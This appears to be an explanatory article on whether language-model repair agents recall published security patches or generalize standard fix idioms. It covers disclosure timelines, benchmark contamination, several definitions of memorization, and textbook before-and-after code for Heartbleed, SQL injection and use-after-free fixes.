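# Recalled patches and general fix patterns in AI vulnerability repair

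## How security flaws are fixed and how models come to see the fixes

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to write code changes that fix security flaws in other software. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reviewed 64 such tools. Some search a fixed stock of possible edits, some fill in templates, some reason formally about what the program does, and some learn from past repairs. The newest tools run on large language models, which learn from large collections of text and code to predict what comes next. They usually work as agents that can open files across a whole project, edit them, compile the program and run it. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent, OpenAI's Codex running the GPT-5.6 Sol model, on 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs, with a budget of at most $5 per flaw. Its repairs passed the usual check for 97.3% of the flaws.

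Those flaws were public, and so were the developers' repairs. A model that correctly repairs a public flaw may have worked out the fix from the code, applied a remedy common in tutorials, or repeated the published patch from its training data. All three can produce the same code, but they support different conclusions about how well the model would protect software that nobody has repaired yet. Telling them apart requires knowing how fixes become public and how they reach a model's training data.

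### From private report to public patch

The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading data, changing data or crashing the program. A weakness is a general type of mistake. MITRE's *CWE-416*, an entry in the public catalogue of weaknesses, covers every program that uses memory after freeing it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier refers to one vulnerability in particular software. Organizations authorized by the CVE Program, often the software's makers, assign the identifiers and publish a short record for each. The US National Vulnerability Database also carries these records, along with the affected versions and references such as a link to the repair.

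An advisory is a notice to users that lists the unsafe versions and the version to install instead. A patch is a change to the code, and the developer patch is the one the project's own maintainers used to fix the flaw. Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository that stores each change as a commit, with a date and a message, so anyone can read the developer patch line by line.

On GitHub, a maintainer who receives a report of a flaw can open a private draft advisory, discuss the flaw there and write the fix in a temporary private fork, a copy of the repository that outsiders cannot see. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* advises maintainers to have a fixed version ready before they publish the advisory. GitHub's staff then review it, add it to a public database and may alert projects that depend on the faulty package, which can take up to 72 hours. According to the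 Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel's developers automatically assign a CVE identifier only after the fix has reached a stable version of the kernel, and they track it by the commit that made the fix.

So a repair can be public before anyone labels it a security repair. Some developers also leave the security purpose out of the commit message, as guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend. *Fixseeker* (2025) calls this silent fixing. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, therefore records both the fix date of each flaw, when the first repairing commit appeared, and the disclosure date, when the National Vulnerability Database published its record of the flaw.

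The time between a patch's release and the announcement of the flaw has shrunk, at least for JavaScript. Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *x.js*, studied packages from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and compared the release of the first patched version with the publication of the advisory. The median gap was 162 days for advisories up to 2018, 64 days for those of 2021, and between one and five days since 2023. Patches still usually come first, and in every year at most 17% of those with known dates came out after the advisory. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader set of packages, where only 453 of 10,532 advisories with a known patch date had a patched release later than GitHub's review.

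After a fix is published, forks that follow the project take in the commit, security researchers write up the flaw, and dataset builders collect the patch. A famous example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University prints the vulnerable function and OpenSSL's own patch in its coding standard for C, to illustrate a rule about library calls. *Lab Exercise oob1*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), has learners re-create the patch in a browser. The page describes both checks they must add and has a hint button and a "give up" button. Someone who knows the fix may therefore never have seen OpenSSL's repository.

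### Three flaws, before and after

Heartbleed is a bounds error: the program reads or writes outside the stretch of memory that it should be using. A client could send the server a short "heartbeat" message, and the server had to send the same data back. The message included a field for the length of its data, and OpenSSL copied as many bytes as that field stated. In shortened form:

```c
/* before */
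n2s(p, payload);            /* read the length the client states */
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);    /* copy that many bytes to the reply */

/* after */
n2s(p, payload);
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;               /* message too short: ignore it */
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);
```

OpenSSL's heartbeat code did not check a message's stated length before copying it, so a client that sent a few bytes and stated a length of many thousands got back whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory. The standard fix is a length check before the copy, which compares the number of bytes the program is about to copy with the number available and stops if there are too few. The patched code adds one byte for the type, two for the length field and sixteen for padding to the stated length, then compares the total with `s->s3->rrec.length`, the size of the record that actually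 arrived. The patch also added an earlier check that discards records too small to hold even an empty heartbeat.

An injection flaw arises when a program pastes a user's text into a command. The example below adapts one from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit for software security. The Java program looks up an account balance in a database:

```java
// before
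String q = "SELECT account_balance FROM user_data"
         + " WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'";
ResultSet r = connection.createStatement().executeQuery(q);

// after
PreparedStatement q = connection.prepareStatement(
    "SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?");
q.setString(1, name);
ResultSet r = q.executeQuery();
```

If someone types `tom' or '1'='1` as the name, the first version returns every row, because it selects rows where the name is "tom" or where 1 equals 1. The second version searches for a customer whose name is that entire string and finds none. The standard fix, a parameterized query, sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can only be a value.

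The last case, use-after-free, concerns memory that a program has already handed back. C programs request memory when they need it and release it with `free`, but a pointer to the released block still holds the old address. Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie, in their textbook on C, gave a deliberately wrong loop for releasing a linked list, a chain of records in which each one stores the address of the next. In slightly different code, their mistake and its repair look like this:

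```c
/* before */
while (item != NULL) {
    free(item);
    item = item->next;      /* reads freed memory */
}

/* after */
while (item != NULL) {
    struct node *rest = item->next;   /* save the address first */
    free(item);
    item = rest;
}
```

The standard fix is to reorder the code so that the memory is released only after its last use. SEI's *MEM30-C. Do not access freed memory* reproduces the textbook's wrong and corrected loops and warns that in real programs the allocation and the release are usually far apart, so the error is hard to recognize. It also describes a 2009 flaw in libwmf, a graphics library, where a function enlarged a block of memory, which can move the block to a new address and free the old one, and then kept writing to the old address. Adding one line that stores the new address fixes it. MITRE also recommends setting a pointer to NULL, a value that points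 nowhere, after each `free`, but only as an extra layer of defense. The program may still crash on the NULL pointer, and complex data structures make this step less useful.

The length check, the parameterized query and the reordered release are fix idioms, which are widely documented remedies for a class of flaw. A programmer can learn them without seeing the project being repaired.

### How a repair test works

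Researchers turn old flaws like these into tests of whether a model can repair them. Each test includes the project's code from before the fix and a proof-of-concept input (PoC) that triggers the vulnerability. For Heartbleed, a PoC would be a short message with a large stated length.

Many memory errors do no visible damage on a given run, so testers of C and C++ programs compile the code with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to the program and reports memory errors as they happen. The best known is AddressSanitizer. When the PoC makes the program access memory it should not, AddressSanitizer stops the run and prints the kind of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. MITRE notes that such tools report the error, not the mistake that caused it. That mistake, the root cause, can be in a different part of the program, so Hu and colleagues distinguish the lines where a vulnerability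 is from the lines a programmer has to change.

The model receives the vulnerable code and usually the sanitizer's report. An agent can also rebuild the program and run the PoC as often as its budget allows. When the model submits a patch, the tester rebuilds the program and runs the PoC again. If the sanitizer reports no error, the patch passes the basic security check, which is weak because it covers a single input. Many evaluations then run the project's own test suite to catch patches that stop the attack by breaking something else. General bug-fixing benchmarks work similarly. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes them as consisting of a buggy version, the developer's patch, some tests that fail until the bug is fixed and others that must keep passing.

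Injection flaws need another signal because exploiting them does not crash the program. Afonso and colleagues have the PoC check for an effect, such as a marker file that an injected command should have created. They also require this check to fail before the attack, so that a PoC cannot succeed by testing for something that was already true.

Testers use the developer patch as a reference. They apply it to confirm that the PoC stops working once the flaw is fixed, and some compare the model's patch with it, either as text or by running both versions on harmless inputs. The developer patch is a good but imperfect reference. Afonso and colleagues found 94 advisories whose PoC still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of those advisories may have recorded the wrong version, but for two popular packages the PoC succeeded even on the latest release. Shen and colleagues checked the developer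 patches behind their own benchmark by hand, discarded cases where the patch left the root cause in place, and removed any unrelated edits from the rest.

### Training data and the cutoff

A model's training data is the text and code it learned from. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of that material. For models that write code, the training data includes huge numbers of public repositories. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing was added to the training data.

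Dataset builders mostly want recent code, because a model trained on old code tends to call functions that libraries have since retired. Wu and colleagues explain that builders therefore take snapshots of repositories, which record the files as they stood on one day, close to the training cutoff. If a project fixed a missing length check in 2021 and a builder copied its files in 2023, the copy contains the function with the check but not the vulnerable version that the model must later repair in a test. Wu and colleagues estimate that more than half of the patches in six common bug-fixing benchmarks survive in their repositories in this way.

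A snapshot of code taken after a fix shows only the repaired version. The training data of a model that learned from it includes the function with the added check, but perhaps not the edit that added it. Advisories, write-ups and lab exercises make that edit visible because they tend to show the broken and repaired versions side by side.

Choosing flaws with CVE records later than a model's training cutoff does not ensure that the model never saw the fixes, because a fix may be published before its CVE record. For example, if an npm package was fixed in May 2021 and the flaw was first announced in a July advisory, roughly the median delay for that year, a model with a June cutoff could have trained on the repaired code. This is less likely for recent npm flaws because the delays have been short. Kernel flaws receive their identifiers after the fix by design, so the commit date is the one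 that matters.

Shen and colleagues give the example of a bug in OpenEXR, a library for image files. OpenEXR's developers had fixed it by adding a boundary check that prints an error message and leaves the function. Codex, working from the vulnerable code, put the same check in the same place with the same return value. It worded the error message slightly differently, added a comment and changed a loop bound that the developers had left alone. The researchers see the resemblance as a possible sign that the developers' patch was in the training data. But a boundary check is also the first fix that a C programming course teaches for this kind of flaw, and the agent could have worked it out from the code. The correct check therefore doesn't show whether Codex recalled the patch.

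## What it means to recall a patch and what it means to generalize

A model recalls a patch when it produces the patch because that patch was in its training data, and would not have produced it otherwise. It generalizes when it writes the patch from knowledge gained across many other examples, and could have done so without seeing that patch in training. Both definitions compare the model with the same model trained without the patch, which usually does not exist. Researchers who study memorization in language models have skipped that comparison, carried it out on small models, or replaced it with a test that needs less computation. The resulting definitions of memorization disagree most about short, common text, which includes many standard security fixes.

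Two invented patches show the disagreement. Each adds one line to a C function:

```c
if (ctx == NULL) return -1;   /* the null check */
if (len > 4093) return -1;    /* the 4093 patch */
```

The null check stops the function when a pointer is null, and C programmers write such checks constantly. The comparison in the 4093 patch is just as ordinary, but we assume that the vulnerable function contains no clue to the number 4093.

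### Extractable memorization

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable one.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the most widely used definition of memorization. It calls a string s extractable with k tokens of context if s directly follows some k-token string p in the training data and the model outputs exactly s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

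Carlini and colleagues tested whether the GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public, reproduced the next 50 tokens of training passages. Larger models reproduced more, as did models given longer prompts. The largest, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33% of the test passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A repair agent reads whole files, so it gives the model plenty of context.

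Some text is predictable enough for a model to complete without having seen it. To measure how much, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

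For a patch, p is the repaired file up to the new line and s is the line itself. The null check and the 4093 patch are both extractable if a model writes them exactly, although any C programmer might write the null check and nobody could guess the 4093 patch. Counts of memorized code also include common code. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), which examined fine-tuned code models, reports that control-flow statements such as `if` and `for` made up 25.2% of the memorized snippets, second only to software licenses.

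Short matches, such as the null check at about ten tokens, are especially weak evidence of recall. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, another model with public training data, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in that data. It wrote the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of them. They ran the same test on passages from entries dated after the training cutoff, which the model could not have memorized, and estimated that predictability alone produces a match 1.84% of the time. Predictability therefore accounts for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token continuations, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

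Current models do produce longer matches. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build 186 software projects from written specifications and measured what share of each agent's 12-token sequences also appeared in the original public project. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 projects each. Eight other models never did, so the specifications alone probably did not cause the overlap. Many of the projects with heavy overlap still failed their tests.

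### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, make the missing comparison directly. Their score for a training example x is:

```
mem(x) =  expected performance on x of models trained with x
        − expected performance on x of models trained without x
```

They measured performance as per-token accuracy, which is how often the model's top choice for the next token is right given all the tokens before it. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of roughly 300, which let them score every document with the same 400 models. Comparing a single pair of models would not have been enough, because two training runs also differ by chance.

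Unusual text scored high. A press notice in all capitals scored 0.65, meaning models trained on it predicted its tokens far better than models trained without it. A notice about stock options scored 0.036, because the collection held many near-copies that differed only in the company and the prices.

The null check would score near zero, because a model trained without this patch would still have been trained on the same line in thousands of other programs. Suppose the 4093 patch has ten tokens, eight of them obvious and two that make up the number. Models trained with the patch get all ten right and models trained without it get eight, so the score is 0.2. That score would hardly stand out, since 85% of the examples in the news collection that Zhang and colleagues used scored no higher than 0.2. It is low because it averages over all the tokens, and a model could have guessed everything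 but the number. The definition allows other performance measures, and for patches the chance of writing the whole line correctly works better. If that chance is 0.6 with the patch in training and one in a million without it, the score is about 0.6.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter variant, contextual memorization. Its baseline is the lowest error that a model trained without a text reaches on that text at any point in training. The text counts as memorized only once training on it pushes the error below this baseline. The contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score, so the null check fails this test too.

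*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) measures memorization by altering a model's input, since retraining a frontier model hundreds of times to score a patch is infeasible. It defines memorization advantage as the difference between the probability a model assigns to an answer given the original input and the probability it assigns given a similar input it has not seen. In practice, the researchers changed each prompt in small steps and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. Eight open code models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their fixes, while scores on several program-repair benchmarks were between 0.5 and 0.8. Djiré and colleagues conclude that the models may be generalizing on CVEFixes. But a model that fails equally on the original and altered prompts also gets a low score, so the result is only weak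 evidence that models do not recall these fixes. Djiré and colleagues also acknowledge that a high score can come from a gap in the model's knowledge.

### Prior-aware memorization

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, also avoid retraining. They start from the probability that a model writes s after p, written P(s|p). By Bayes' rule,

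```
P(s|p) = P(s) × P(p|s) / P(p)
```

P(s) is the probability of s regardless of what comes before it, and the rest of the right-hand side measures how closely s is tied to p. P(s|p) can therefore be high because s is common everywhere or because the model links s to this particular p. For example, "John Doe" is a likely ending for "The murder was committed by" even if the model has never seen that sentence.

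A training sequence is prior-aware memorized if it passes two tests:

```
P(s|p) > m     and     P(s|p) / P(s) > n
```

The threshold m ensures that the model is reasonably likely to write the text at all, and n ensures that the text is much more likely after its own beginning than in general. To estimate P(s), Tiwari and colleagues gave the model 5,000 random passages of training text, calculated the probability of s after each, and averaged the results. They set m at 0.01 for four-token endings and 0.0001 for 50-token endings. They set n separately for each model, as the average ratio over text known to be easy to predict.

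They applied the test to OPT models (125 million to 13 billion parameters) and Llama models (up to 13 billion), using passages from each family's training data. One set had 50 tokens of context followed by a four-token name, and another had 50 tokens followed by 50 more. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences labeled memorized under the extractable definition failed the test, meaning they are statistically common, and the share was highest for names. The endings whose likelihood rose least after their context were mostly places and well-known people, while the product name "Corsair Gold AX850" was 1,560 times likelier after its own context than in general. About 40% of sequences failed even in a set where each sequence occurs only once in the training data.

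These percentages depend on n, and Tiwari and colleagues say their choice of n does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. They checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization on just 50 sequences, retraining one small model for each, and found a correlation of 0.71. They recommend the ratio for ranking sequences, not as a replacement for the counterfactual score. They also tested only base models, whereas repair agents run on models further trained to follow instructions.

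The ratio has a more basic problem when it is applied unchanged to patches. Random training text includes news stories, recipes and code in other languages, and almost none of it would lead a model to write `if (ctx == NULL) return -1;`, so nearly any line of C would look memorized. For repair, P(s) should come from other code with the same flaw, such as functions that use an unchecked pointer, with the variable names adjusted to fit the patch. This choice of baseline is an inference, because none of these papers applies the ratio to repair. The figures below are invented to show how much the choice matters.

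| | Null check | 4093 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the patch after its own vulnerable function | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average chance after random training text | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 |
| Ratio, with random text as the baseline | 9,000 | 600 million |
| Average chance after other code with the same flaw | 0.75 | 0.000001 |
| Ratio, with similar code as the baseline | 1.2 | 600,000 |

Both patches are extractable, because when a continuation has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding always produces it. Both also have very large ratios against random text, so only the comparison with similar code distinguishes them.

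Cooper and colleagues argue for the same kind of baseline in ordinary text. They compare each training passage with controls, which are passages of the same source, format and length that the model cannot have seen. If N is the number of controls, they calculate

```
p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)
```

and claim memorization only when this value is small. With 99 controls, the smallest possible value is 0.01. For a patch, the controls could be fixes for the same class of flaw that developers published after the training cutoff. A null check would score about as high as many of them, and the 4093 patch should beat them all.

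Cooper and colleagues then add a practical condition to the definition of extractable text. Besides clearing the threshold set by the controls, the text must be almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts by a user. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A developer who asks for a repair tries perhaps a handful of times, so a model may have memorized a patch that never appears in its repairs.

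### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, classify memorized text by why a model might be able to reproduce it. They worked with the Pythia models and every 64-token training sequence whose second half a model completed from the first. Their rules are simple:

- Recitation covers sequences with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licenses and standard web-page code.
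- Reconstruction covers sequences that repeat a short pattern or count upward, such as `23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3`. A model can continue these without having seen them.
- Recollection covers everything else, which means rare text with no obvious pattern.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorized text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorized text in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest, which had 12 billion parameters.

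A fix idiom, such as a length check or a parameterized query, best fits the general idea of reconstruction, because the model has learned a template and fills in names from the surrounding code. But Prashanth and colleagues' rules would usually classify it differently. The bare line `if (ctx == NULL) return -1;` has many duplicates, so it counts as recitation. With the surrounding function included, the same line may have no duplicates. Because it follows neither a repeating nor a counting pattern, it would then be classified as recollection, like the 4093 patch, which a model would have to remember. Prashanth and colleagues say that these two patterns do not cover every template, and they found that recollected code consisted largely of templates their rules had missed.

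Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether Prashanth and colleagues' three categories correspond to different processes inside the model. They trained image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from the model's attention weights, numbers that show which earlier tokens the model draws on as it writes each new one. Recollection did not form a distinct group. Dividing memorized text into two groups worked much better: "guess", where the beginning of a passage largely determines its ending, and "recall", which covers the rest. The weakest category scored 89.0% in this scheme and 64.7% in the original one, where 100% is perfect.

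The null check would often count as a guess, since the pointer's name is already in the function and the same return value may be too. A parameterized query is harder to classify. Dentan and colleagues identify guesses mostly by how much the ending of a text overlaps with its beginning, and a vulnerable Java file may not contain `PreparedStatement`. A model that writes it has learned the idiom from training data, though not necessarily from this project's patch. Neither scheme has a category for knowledge gathered from many different texts, such as fix idioms.

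### Deleting the text and training again

If a model can complete a passage only because it saw that passage, then deleting the passage and training again should stop it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tried this in four steps:

1. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
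2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether it wrote the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When Liu and colleagues instead deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the models completed about 1% of them.

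They then searched the original data for text close to a random sample of the surviving sequences, and found near-copies of every sequence in the sample. The sequences that survived the strictest deletion were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The experiment produced no case in which a model composed a distinctive passage without similar text to work from. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a different small model, which completed 74.4% of the deleted sequences.

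Liu and colleagues also showed that models can memorize a text from copies that only partly match it. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen, created as many as 2,000 damaged versions of each, and briefly trained the models on only these versions. Even when every second token was replaced with a random one, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to reproduce the original text exactly.

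Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as a reason to distrust extraction. In their view, a model that has seen near-copies of a text has seen the text, so its ability to complete it is still evidence of memorization. Liu and colleagues describe many of the surviving sequences as members of the training data in all but the formal sense. The two groups agree on most of the facts but disagree about how exact a copy has to be to count as the same text.

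Deleting OpenSSL's Heartbleed commit from a model's training data would leave copies of the fix in SEI's coding standard and in other projects that adopted it. If a model trained on the remaining data still wrote OpenSSL's check, it could have recalled the patch from one of those copies. To show that a model can write the fix without having seen it, researchers would have to remove every near-copy of the patch but keep the ordinary length checks from which a model could generalize.

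### Three hard cases

Suppose ten forks of a project contain the 4093 patch. Under the extractable definition, the copies make memorization more likely. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced text that was repeated only a few times in the training data, and that the rate rose steadily with more copies. The counterfactual score, however, tends to fall as copies increase. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of duplicates.

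The score drops because more than nine in ten of the models "without" the patch have seen it in another fork. Each model trains on a random quarter of the documents, so a model that lacks one fork's copy has a 0.75⁹ chance, about 7.5%, of also lacking the other nine. The models that have seen another copy can also produce the number 4093, so the score is close to zero for a patch that the model may have memorized. The score is correct for that one file, but a claim about the patch requires counting all ten copies as one example.

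Forks also distort the comparison with similar code. If the baseline includes a fork that already contained the fix at training time, the baseline will score high and the patch will look common. Cooper and colleagues had the same problem with books. Their control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published after the training cutoff, and they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already memorized.

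Suppose the training data includes no copy of the 4093 patch, only an advisory notice that the developers now reject lengths over 4093. The extractable definition does not apply, because the code was never in the training data. The counterfactual score does not apply either, because it measures how training on an example changes the model's performance on that same example.

Zhang and colleagues define a related quantity, counterfactual influence, for the effect of one text on another:

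```
infl(x → x') =  expected performance on x' of models trained with x
              − expected performance on x' of models trained without x
```

Here x is the advisory and x' is the patch. In the experiments, strong influence came almost entirely from near-identical texts, such as the same news report on two websites. But the models were small, and the researchers expected more capable ones to show influence between texts that have the same meaning but few words in common.

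Later evidence supports them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, further trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on items that matched benchmark questions in content but used different wording. Scores on other questions from the same benchmark rose about as much as they did after training on exact copies, and sometimes more. Training on items that were only about similar topics did not help. The gains did not carry over to related benchmarks, so the models had not improved at the general skill.

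An advisory should count as a copy of the patch if a programmer could write the patch from it. A model that needed the advisory to find 4093 has recalled the fix, even though it wrote the code itself. OWASP's general advice on parameterized queries is different because it names no project and applies to flaws that nobody has found yet.

**A patch recalled in outline but rewritten.** A model may remember what a patch does and write it with other names and in another order. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, call this functional memorization, and require three things of a model's version of a training function:

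1. It behaves like the original, which in their tests means that at least 80% of the outputs match.
2. Its text differs from the original, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences.
3. A reference model, as similar as possible but without exposure to the function, does not produce code that behaves the same way.

For OLMo 3, the reference model was an earlier copy, saved before the model trained on the data in question. Both models received a function's name, its parameters and any code before it, and wrote the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and each new version on about ten inputs. Across four models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. In one case, the target model wrote completely different code from the original but reproduced its values for particular cities, while the reference model produced something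 unrelated.

For the largest model, 92.2% of the functions that met the behavior test did not look like copies, so checks based on text would have missed them. The functions that the model reproduced in rewritten form had on average 83 counterparts in the training data with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Meeus and colleagues caution that their reference models lacked other training data besides the functions under test, so better general coding ability may explain some of the cases.

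For patches, the first condition does little to identify recall, because two correct null checks behave alike whoever wrote them, as do two correct reorderings of a `free`. Whether a standard fix like these was recalled therefore depends on the third condition. The 4093 patch is easier to recognize, because even a rewritten version would reject a length of 4094 and accept 4093.

Codex's OpenEXR repair, which matched the developers' check but not their exact text, may be a case of this kind. To find out, researchers would need to test whether a version of the model trained without the fix still writes the check.

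## How much of a security patch the standard remedy determines

A model trained without a project's patch could still write much of it, because the fix idiom and the surrounding code settle many of the details. A patch that adds a check combines four choices:

- the template, meaning the kind of edit, such as "compare two lengths and stop if there is too little room"
- the values in the template: which variable to test, and against which limit
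- the place where the edit goes
- the failure action, meaning what the program does when the check fails

OpenSSL's Heartbleed patch breaks down like this:

| Choice | OpenSSL's patch | Where an engineer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Compare the length needed with the length available | The standard fix for bounds errors |
| Values | `1 + 2 + payload + 16` and `s->s3->rrec.length` | The message format and OpenSSL's own record structure |
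| Place | After the code reads the stated length, before `memcpy` | The order of the existing statements |
| Failure action | `return 0`, with no reply | The heartbeat specification, which requires servers to discard such messages silently |

An engineer who knew the idiom and the specification could make all four choices without seeing OpenSSL's patch, but might write the check differently. For example, `payload > s->s3->rrec.length - 19` rejects the same messages as the patch, provided an earlier check has removed records shorter than 19 bytes.

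### Bounds errors

In *VulKey*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the most common edit in repairs of out-of-bounds writes was inserting a range check, which appeared in 121 of the 234 repairs they counted. They made the count while building a repair tool from past C and C++ patches. They had GPT-4.1 reduce each patch to a type of edit and the short piece of added code that provides the protection, and then inspected 249 repairs of out-of-bounds writes by hand.

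The values in those checks varied widely. Some patches compared against a length calculated earlier in the function, and others against the height of an image. One returned if a payload was shorter than 22 bytes, and another rejected an index below 0 or above 15. Although such numbers can look arbitrary inside a function, an engineer could find these two without seeing the patch, because 22 is a protocol's limit and 15 is the last index of an array.

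Checks are also the most common repair across all kinds of flaws. In *Not Just Any Example*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,816 security patches from 348 C and C++ repositories, used language models to sort them by main repair approach, and audited 100 by hand.

| Repair approach | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Reject an operation when a required condition fails | 53.9% |
| Keep an object valid while the program uses it | 7.9% |
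| Initialize or clear memory | 7.8% |
| Correct a missing or repeated release | 6.1% |
| Limit a length, count or workload | 5.2% |
| Correct a size, offset or index | 4.7% |
| Coordinate access to shared data | 3.4% |
| Allocate enough space | 2.8% |
| Remove unneeded permissions or features | 2.6% |
| Correct a number's type | 2.3% |
| Keep input separate from instructions | 0.8% |
| Return errors that the code used to ignore | 0.6% |
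| Undetermined | 1.8% |

They also grouped patches with similar code changes and read the groups for narrower patterns. Several of these concern lengths. One caps a length at the buffer's total capacity, and another caps it at the space that remains after the starting point. Suppose a program copies data into a 100-byte buffer, starting at byte 60. A check against the capacity would allow an 80-byte copy, which runs 40 bytes past the end. The check has to use the remaining 40 bytes:

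```c
/* reject the copy */
if (len > sizeof(buf) - off) return -1;

/* or shorten it */
if (len > sizeof(buf) - off) len = sizeof(buf) - off;
```

The two versions apply the same limit in the same place but differ in what happens when a message exceeds it. The standard remedy allows either rejecting the message, which loses all of it, or shortening it, which keeps part.

Nor does a bounds error always call for a check. Liu and colleagues compare three repairs of code that could read outside a table:

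- Linux's `sock_diag` code received a number for a type of network connection that it did not support. The patch rejects such numbers.
- The tpm2-tss library, which communicates with security chips, had a table of 255 entries but supported a code that needed the 256th. The patch enlarges the table.
- Linux's driver for the ib700, a timer that restarts a frozen computer, searched a table of timeouts with `>`. The search missed the valid maximum of 30 seconds and ended at index −1. The patch changes `>` to `>=`.

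The right fix template depends on whether the program should accept the request. Two engineers who understand the program would probably agree on this, but they couldn't decide it from the label "bounds error" alone. In tpm2-tss, for example, a check would have stopped the bad read but also broken a supported feature.

The third repair also shows that a patch can keep the failure action already in the code. FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, and radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, fixed bounds errors with the same change from `>` to `>=`. When the condition holds, FreeRDP returns an error, radare2 skips the entry and the ib700 driver stops searching. Anyone who made this change would have kept the same failure action as the developer.

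Project-specific names are sometimes just as easy to get. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence-Level Approach to Understanding Software Vulnerability Fixes*, use the example of CVE-2017-12893, a flaw in the network analyzer tcpdump. A loop moved a pointer forward by a length taken from the packet, then read from the new position without checking it. The developers added one line:

```c
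while (*s) {
    if (s >= maxbuf)
        return(-1);
    ND_TCHECK2(*s, 1);
    s += (*s) + 1;
    ND_TCHECK2(*s, 1);    /* the added line */
}
```

`ND_TCHECK2` is tcpdump's own macro for a bounds check. If the data lies outside the captured packet, the macro jumps to the end of the function, which returns −1. The function already contained the patch's `ND_TCHECK2` line twice, so an engineer could have copied it from there. A model that writes the line therefore hasn't necessarily memorized the patch, even though general C tutorials don't cover the macro.

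### Injection

For a simple database query, the standard remedy determines almost the entire patch. OWASP's cheat sheet lists parameterized queries first among its defenses against SQL injection, and MITRE's catalog entry for the flaw also recommends mechanisms that keep data separate from code. The patch puts a placeholder in the query wherever the old code pasted in text, and passes that text separately as a value. The edit has to go where the program builds and runs the query. The developer doesn't have to decide how the program should handle hostile text, because a search for it finds no match.

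Two Java programmers who repaired the account-balance query would therefore both write a `PreparedStatement` with a `?` placeholder and `setString(1, name)`. They might name the statement differently or use the project's own database functions, if it has any, but almost nothing in such a patch could identify its source.

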